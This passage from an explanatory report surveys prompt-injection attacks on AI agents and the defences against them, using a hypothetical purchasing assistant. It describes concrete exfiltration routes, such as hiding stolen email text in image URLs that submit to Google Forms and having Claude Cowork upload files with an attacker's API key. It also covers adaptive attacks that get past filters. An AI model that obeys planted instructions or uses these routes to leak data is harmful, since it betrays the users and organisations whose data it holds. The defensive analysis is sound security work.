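The agencies add that the company's logs would show a trusted agent carrying out approved functions, which would delay detection. Similarly, Claw Times reports that in Capsule's test of Copilot Studio, the company's data loss prevention tool, which is meant to stop confidential data from leaving, did not react because the email went out through a legitimate Outlook function. One of Microsoft's own safety mechanisms did flag the request as suspicious, but the data left anyway.

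That warning shows why the fourth premise has to be worded narrowly. A harmful action may pass a login check and still be detectable in another way. The fraudulent payment, for example, goes to an account that doesn't match the one in the supplier's contract. Ordinary software could compare the two account numbers and stop the payment without interpreting the email. Firewalls and login checks don't make such comparisons, and the comparison would miss the fraud if the stranger had already planted a forged supplier form in the company's records.

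Monitoring can also catch an attacker who needs several tries, because failed tool calls may reveal someone refining an attack. A company that records these calls could respond before an attack succeeds, but it would get no such warning if the first attempt worked.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Tymshare's problem had a solution, and so does SQL injection, an attack on databases that closely resembles prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have an equivalent solution. The NCSC published the post in December 2025.

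SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose the manufacturer's website has a box where customers look up an order by its number. If the programmer was careless, the software inserts the customer's text directly into an SQL command. An attacker can then type something that the database runs as another command, and may be able to copy or change everything in the database.

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The software sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the customer's text separately as the value for that gap. Because the database processes commands and data differently, it treats the text only as something to look up, whatever the text contains.

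A language model reads everything in its context window as one sequence and doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy, and describes role training, markers around outside content and attack detection as attempts to add that distinction. The post advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

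Official vulnerability records still describe these attacks in terms used for older ones. MITRE's entry for the Copilot Studio flaw classifies it as command injection, defined as "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command". In an SQL attack, the special elements might be quotation marks, which software can find and neutralize, but a plain English request to send customer records to another address contains no comparable elements.

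The NCSC argument is persuasive about the kind of protection available, but we can't tell from it how often a model will fail. Models can learn to resist nearly all familiar attacks without a strict boundary, but they lack the guarantee that parameterised queries give for untested inputs. David C writes about current models and says only that complete mitigation may never come. OpenAI takes a similar view in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), comparing prompt injection to scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access or information).

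The comparison with SQL understates the problem in one respect. A parameterised query stops a database from running a customer's text as a command, but the database will still store a false account number if someone enters one. The forged supplier form exploited that weakness.

David C passes on a design rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, while the purchasing assistant was reading a stranger's email, it could do only what a stranger may do, which does not include paying invoices. The rule resembles Hardy's solution, except that it restricts the whole agent, because nobody can reliably tell which sentence influenced which decision. The drawback is that the assistant could no longer pay the invoice it had just read, so a person or another program would have to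 do that.

SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. In a post, David C writes that it peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases but few had dealt with the risk, and that safer defaults came only after a decade of leaks. David C warns that companies could repeat this history if they add language models to most of their applications before thinking about prompt injection.

### Filters that read the content

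One objection to this argument is that companies can now buy filters that do consider what a sentence might lead a model to do. These filters, which vendors often call AI firewalls, sit between the agent and the outside world and are meant to separate planted instructions from ordinary text.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring. Alongside several ordinary tasks, the email included a claim that the reader's assistant was authorized to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. To detect it, a filter would have to know whether the restructuring was real and whether the company used that system. OpenAI compares this to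 detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The post advises companies to distrust any product whose makers say it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who can explain how theirs reduces the risk.

A filter can still do very well in tests. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) presents two, both language models with a narrow task. The Minimizer checks each tool call before the software carries it out and removes private information that the user's task doesn't require. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to remove anything that looks like a planted instruction. Both receive the user's original request, which gives them some basis for judging what belongs.

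The researchers tried them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 security tests set in banking, travel, office work and Slack. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Standard injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
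| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The standard detector was secure partly because it made the agent useless. This was even clearer on another benchmark, τ-bench, where the detector stopped every attack but cut the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 51.7% to 6.9%. The Sanitizer also stopped every attack on τ-bench, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than it did with no defence. On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer lowered the agent's completion rate by about nine percentage points when there was no attack. Of the nine clearest failures the researchers examined, most were the agent's own mistakes, and only two happened because the Sanitizer removed something necessary.

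Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are too easy and partly broken, and they do not conclude that the problem is solved. Many of the planted instructions were easy to identify because of their formatting, such as special tags. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent couldn't complete the task even if it ignored the attacker.

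Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent had chosen them, and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3% without any defence. A vendor that made the same change while testing an ineffective filter could have wrongly credited the filter with most of that drop.

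The researchers then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on the Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The standard attacks never worked. Seven new templates, which disguised the instruction as harmless technical information about the message, succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Finally, a model that knew about the defence revised its attacks over ten rounds with feedback and succeeded in another 17.5%, bringing the total to 30%. Against PromptArmor, a rival filtering method that shares its name with a security firm, the attacks succeeded in 75.5% of cases, mostly at the template stage.

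Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider this a good result for the Sanitizer, since the attacker had to work much harder. That is reasonable, but 30% is much higher than the 0% on the original benchmark, and the filter was the same in both tests. Nasr and colleagues similarly found that defences with nearly perfect scores failed once attackers adapted. GPT-4o is also an old model, so neither figure predicts what a company would see with a current agent.

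Better training may not help a content filter catch false information. If an invoice gives a thief's account number but contains no instructions to the agent, the filter has nothing to remove.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A company can also accept that its agent will sometimes be fooled and restrict where the agent may send data. Such rules block some theft. Willison describes a rule that lets Anthropic's Claude open only web addresses that the user entered or a search returned. If a planted instruction tells Claude to add the user's answers to an attacker's address and open it, the software blocks the request even if the instruction fooled the model. Ayush Paul's attack used a gap in this rule that Anthropic has since closed.

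Two cases from January 2026 show a more general weakness. The first involved Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how the firm's researchers sent a test user an email containing instructions. The user never opened it, but asked the assistant to summarize the past hour's mail. The assistant retrieved that email along with confidential ones, then put the confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer.

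Superhuman let the browser load material only from a list of approved sites. The attacker's own site wasn't on the list, but docs.google.com, where Google hosts its online forms, was. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the stolen text as an answer to a form the researchers controlled. They obtained parts of more than 40 emails in one response, and the full text of several in other tests, including legal and medical information. EchoLeak had also combined an image with an approved service.

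PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. The researchers had also found that the assistant's web search could open any address. An attacker using the search wouldn't have needed Google, so the approved list at least made the other route harder to find.

The second case concerned Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine that blocks connections to almost every outside domain. Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could steal files through one of the exceptions, the service that Anthropic's customers use to send files to its models. A document that the user had uploaded contained hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload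 a confidential loan document to that account. The software never asked a person to approve anything.

The upload would have passed a login check too, because the key was genuine and belonged to the attacker, who was a real customer. A rule that permits a whole domain can't distinguish the victim's account from anyone else's on the same service.

PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, it got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records. Johann Rehberger had earlier reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product, which Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

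Both cases were researchers' demonstrations, and PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, but the vendors' responses confirm that the flaws were real. Similar routes have appeared since. In April 2026 PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's Codex could leak a user's emails through a Google form, and OpenAI then fixed the flaw. SearchLeak sent data out through Microsoft's Bing image search.

Approving a destination protects data only if outsiders can't collect it there, and on large public services they often can. In ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a check called Safe Url that covers the data as well as the destination. It is designed to detect when a web address would pass information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. OpenAI described this check in March but did not list Codex among the products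 that had it.

None of these limits would prevent the $3,200 loss, because the payment order goes to the company's usual payment system and contains no secrets, only the wrong account number.

### Stronger login checks

Thieves can also take the money by stealing the assistant's key, a problem that better login checks do address. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents' keys can be stolen when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly. A stolen key can be more useful to a thief than a clever email, because the thief can give orders directly without having to trick the model. The losses can also be far larger. Thieves used stolen credentials to take about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, while the Grok and Bankr theft involved at most about $200,000. A company that can't fix both problems at once might sensibly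 start with its keys.

Login checks can also reduce the number of people who can attempt a manipulation. If the public form in the Copilot Studio case had required a customer account, strangers could not have used it, and the company would have had a name to investigate. But the company would have lost enquiries from people who weren't customers yet, and a customer could still have used the form for an attack.

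Checking an agent's permissions more often does little to stop these attacks. The agencies criticize systems that verify permissions only at startup, because the agent can keep using a permission that should have ended. Checking before every payment would fix that problem, but it would still approve the $3,200 payment, because the assistant has permission to make it at every check.

### The claim that survives

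The six agencies advise organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks rather than create an entirely separate kind of security. They recommend applying established principles such as least privilege and continuous monitoring, and giving agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice is compatible with the Frontier Model Forum's statement that existing frameworks were not designed for agents, because a framework can contain useful tools for limiting damage even if nobody designed it for software that can be manipulated with words.

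The evidence indicates that when an agent's job includes reading text from people its owner doesn't control, perimeter controls do not prevent that text from manipulating it. Some infrastructure controls do limit the resulting damage. For example, the manufacturer's $5,000 limit caps what the assistant can lose on a false invoice, although it can't make the assistant recognize one.

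## Which measures do reduce the risk

The purchasing assistant's $5,000 limit holds whatever an email contains, because the payment system enforces it and the model can't change it. Security engineers call a control like this deterministic because fixed rules decide the outcome, not a model's judgement. David C advises designers to put deterministic safeguards first and to treat measures that make the model harder to manipulate as an addition.

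### Limiting what the agent can do

David C suggests estimating the harm an injection could cause by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. By that test, anyone who can email the purchasing assistant can read the supplier contracts, write to any address and pay any account up to $5,000 at a time.

Least privilege limits the harm an attacker can cause by giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. A manufacturer could let its purchasing assistant pay only accounts in a supplier register, open only purchasing documents and write only to addresses on file. These limits apply equally to a jailbreak, a planted instruction and a backdoor, because the software checks each action regardless of what prompted it. They don't prevent harm that falls within the permissions, such as overpaying a real supplier.

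Limiting an agent's permissions makes it less flexible. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter version, in which an agent gets each permission only for the task that needs it and loses it afterwards. The Forum notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections an agent can reach. Willison reports that Johann Rehberger, after breaking Claude Code's auto mode, recommended running all unattended coding agents in sandboxes with limited outgoing connections and no access to home folders or stored keys. Malicious code might still run there, but it would have access to little worth stealing. A sandbox does not prevent a manipulated agent from making payments it has permission to make.

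*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a check placed in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or a connection. ARGUS compares each operation with the user's task and stops only the offending process, so the agent can try another way. On a benchmark with 126 attack runs, it blocked between 61.1% and 100% of attacks depending on the model, and 74.1% on average, while the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness. A company can add ARGUS without rebuilding its agent, but it also needs other controls, because ARGUS missed about a quarter of the attacks on average.

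A stricter rule is that an agent's authority should drop to that of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state a similar principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, where once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The rule covers planted instructions however they are worded, but not jailbreak attempts by an employee, who already has the authority. Its drawback is that the assistant could not pay an invoice it had just read.

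### The lethal trifecta and Lockdown Mode

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a narrower rule that deals only with data theft. It warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

By connecting tools from different providers, users can unknowingly give an agent the ability to read untrusted content, access private data and send information out. A single tool can also combine all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read bug reports from strangers, open private code and publish the result. For an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, limiting the agent's access to the inbox, or sending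 only to approved recipients.

An agent can be dangerous without having all three parts of the trifecta. The thief who used Grok to empty a Bankr wallet needed no private data, and an attacker who wants an agent to send $3,200 to the wrong account doesn't need any either.

Willison (2026) considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts it in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the mode for enterprise and similar plans in February and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). With the mode on, ChatGPT reads only cached copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT also can't download files or fetch images from the web, and its agent mode and deep research feature are off.

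According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, memory and file uploads still work when the mode is on, and Codex keeps its network access. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps remain available unless an administrator removes them. OpenAI advises administrators not to let apps write anything that an attacker might be able to see. The Superhuman emails were stolen that way, when they were written to a Google form.

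With the mode on, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong, and OpenAI does not guarantee that no data will leak. The mode also removes much of what makes ChatGPT an agent, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. Willison likes it because no AI model decides what to block. But he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined data thief. That seems right, since OpenAI says the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some of the risks of network access.

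### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text determine which actions it takes. It combines Willison's earlier proposal to split the agent between two models with a form of the capabilities that Hardy recommended for the confused deputy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant to pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice to the account listed in the supplier register.

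1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or documents. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the account and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the text of the invoice without showing it to the planning model.
3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter passes the invoice to a second model that has no tools. This reading model returns a number.
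4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may see it, and keeps track of which values went into which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call and the tags on its values, then allows or refuses it.

If the invoice contains an instruction to use a different account, the planning model never reads it. The reading model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a wrong amount. If the program had taken the account number from the invoice, the number's tag would show its source, and a policy could block the payment.

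*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that under a fixed plan, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can still make one of the reading model's answers wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. Policies have to catch these wrong answers, and good policies are hard to write. An example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any transfer where untrusted text influenced the recipient or the amount. The manufacturer couldn't adopt it, because the amount always comes from a supplier's invoice.

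Tags can also miss a leak. If a program does one thing when a confidential note says yes and another when it says no, an outsider who sees what the program does learns what the note said, even though no tagged value was sent out. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further weaknesses in CaMeL's defences and uses a formally verified interpreter.

### How well CaMeL performs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark in which one agent passes work to several specialists. Each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration.

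| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The researchers turned off all the policies, so the improvement comes entirely from separating planning from reading. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. For GPT-5.5, these tests therefore show fewer completed tasks and no benefit. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model would be to protect against attacks that the benchmark leaves out, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks could succeed where these failed.

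Other measurements of CaMeL's drawbacks vary widely. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL and 6.3 without a defence. Both papers present a competing defence, and the first had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the test, so they may show CaMeL at its worst. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that CaMeL needed nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

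Results also depend on whether an agent can plan its task in advance. An agent asked to pay a named bill, for example, can plan from the start to read the file and send the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. It introduces 60 tasks in which the agent has to replan and to follow some helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. CaMeL and similar defences lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. Paying invoices is predictable work, so the defences would lose less of their usefulness for the purchasing assistant than for an agent that does open-ended research.

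Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents give one another orders. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments, a coordinating agent had to get job applicants' details from a database through a second agent, then have a third send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents without changing their plans. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as a trusted order, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

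Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. No attack then succeeded on any model, and task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average.

### Simpler and looser designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can be reliably safe. They propose limiting the tasks an agent can do to make it safer, and describe six design patterns for doing so.

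| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it comes from a third party | Anything not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email | Reacting to what it finds |
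| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles a reading model's results without seeing them | Corrupt the text that the reading model writes | Plans that depend on the content |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program uses | Steps that the program didn't foresee |
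| Context minimization | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer from within the search results | Answers that reflect how the user asked |

Context minimization is the measure aimed at hostile users. If a customer asks a manufacturer's AI sales assistant for a quote and adds an argument for a huge discount, the software first turns the request into a database search. It then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes the quote from the search results alone.

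Researchers have since tried to recover some of the lost flexibility. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and can send only short hints to a second agent, which acts. This greatly reduced successful attacks and preserved much of the original agent's usefulness. However, a hint can still carry an instruction, and the design has no formal guarantee. *ToolFence* approves tool calls that match a plan drawn up in advance and sends only the exceptions to a model for review. The agent took 1.63 times as long as it did with no defence. *CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan before the agent makes its first tool call. If the plan breaks a rule, the planning model gets an explanation and can try again, so the agent doesn't get halfway through a task before a policy blocks it.

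*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has to write long programs in advance to handle what the screen might show, and this accounts for most of the cost.

### Training, monitoring and human approval

Training a model to resist manipulation can help against both jailbreaks and planted instructions, and it takes away almost none of the user's flexibility. But training doesn't limit the damage when it fails, so companies also have another model or a person check the agent's actions.

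Anthropic compared human approval with automated review for Claude Code. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, would have blocked it in 937 cases (89%).

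Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than a company's staff. Figures from real use show a similar pattern, though. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most of the individual requests are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they get fewer requests and each one covers more.

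Anthropic wants customers to use auto mode, so it has an interest in the result. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks meant to get past the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's secrets outside, but it can only block attempts it recognizes. Rehberger's attack came after Anthropic's nearly perfect results against planted instructions. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command that would have done so.

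### Documents, memory and training data

Measures against poisoned data have much less testing behind them than CaMeL or auto mode, but the attacks themselves indicate where controls would help.

The most useful measure for documents is to check the source before the agent can search the file. The manufacturer could hold every supplier form until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on record. This takes staff time, and nobody could do it for every public web page. Keeping account numbers in a register that allows only verified changes would take less work than checking every document that might mention one.

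Each stored passage should carry a record of who supplied it and when. Administrators can then block the agent from using bank account details from an unverified form, and if they discover one forgery, they can find everything else from the same sender. The record can't show whether a genuine supplier is telling the truth.

An agent also needs similar controls when it saves something to memory. Text from a stranger's email can go into a note, which the agent treats as the company's own in the next session. The danger is similar in a chain of CaMeL agents, where Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy is to keep each value's origin attached to it. This should work for notes too, although they tested it only between agents.

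The simplest rule is that the assistant saves no note unless an employee has seen the exact wording and confirmed it. This also covers "Summarize with AI" buttons, whose hidden requests reach the model as if the user had written them. The assistant would lose some harmless and useful notes, such as how often a supplier bills, if nobody approved them. Some people will approve notes without reading them, as the testers did.

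A company that uses someone else's model can't inspect the model's training data. The developer can record where each text came from and verify that files haven't changed since collection, but neither step detects a page that was already poisoned when it was collected. The company does control any further training it does itself, and it could leave out records of sessions in which the assistant read outside text.

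Limits on the agent's actions matter most here because they work even if nobody knows about the backdoor. CaMeL's separation of the planner from the reading model would also help in some cases. A trigger in a supplier's invoice would reach only the reading model, which has no tools, but a trigger in an employee's request would still reach the planner.

### The purchasing assistant, redesigned

With these measures, a planning model would receive only the employee's request, and a model without tools would read the mail. The payment software would take the account from the register and compare the amount with the purchase order, and the $5,000 limit would still apply. The assistant would send emails only to registered addresses, and changing the register would require a phone call.

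| Attack | What prevents or limits it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with an instruction to pay another account | The account comes from the register | The reading model returns a wrong amount that happens to fit an order |
| Email asking for the supplier contracts | The reading model can't send mail, and strangers' addresses aren't registered | Hostile text finds its way into a reply to a real supplier |
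| Forged supplier form | An employee phones the supplier before the details change | The employee skips the call |
| Instruction planted in the notes | An employee must confirm each note | The employee confirms it without reading |
| Backdoor in the model | The limits on payments and recipients | Harm within those limits |

The assistant is now slower and more expensive to run. It can no longer follow delivery instructions in a supplier's email unless the plan allowed for them, and employees have to do some work that it used to do.

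A false invoice that contains no instruction can still be paid. Suppose the packaging supplier delivers 600 boxes and bills for the 800 on the order. The reading model extracts $3,200 correctly, the amount matches the order, and the money goes to the supplier's real account. The company overpays even though every AI-specific defence has worked. Only a count in the warehouse would reveal the shortfall, and the same would be true if a person had processed the invoice.

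CaMeL also doesn't protect against dishonest users, because it takes the employee's request as the authority for the whole plan. If an employee asks the assistant to pay a friend's company for work it never did, the planning model will write a program that makes the payment. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't prevent this, because the payment looks routine. Accountants usually prevent this kind of fraud by not letting any one person both register a supplier and order a payment to it, and the payment software can enforce that rule on the assistant's users too.

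### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

David C's December 2025 post for the NCSC mainly gives advice on design and refers organisations to CaMeL and to the patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

The 2026 guidance deals more with whether and how to deploy agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes the work agents can automate as repetitive, well-defined and low-risk, which matches the tasks on which CaMeL loses least. In August, the NCSC called for sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. By October, NIST and two other US agencies had set out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which an agent goes rogue, which Townsend (2026) covers in *US Agencies Detail Incident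 Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

Oversight is the easiest recommendation for companies to carry out badly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals may create only an illusion of oversight if people click through them, as Anthropic's testers did. The manufacturer would probably be better protected by asking an employee to approve the few bank account changes each year than by asking for approval of every payment.
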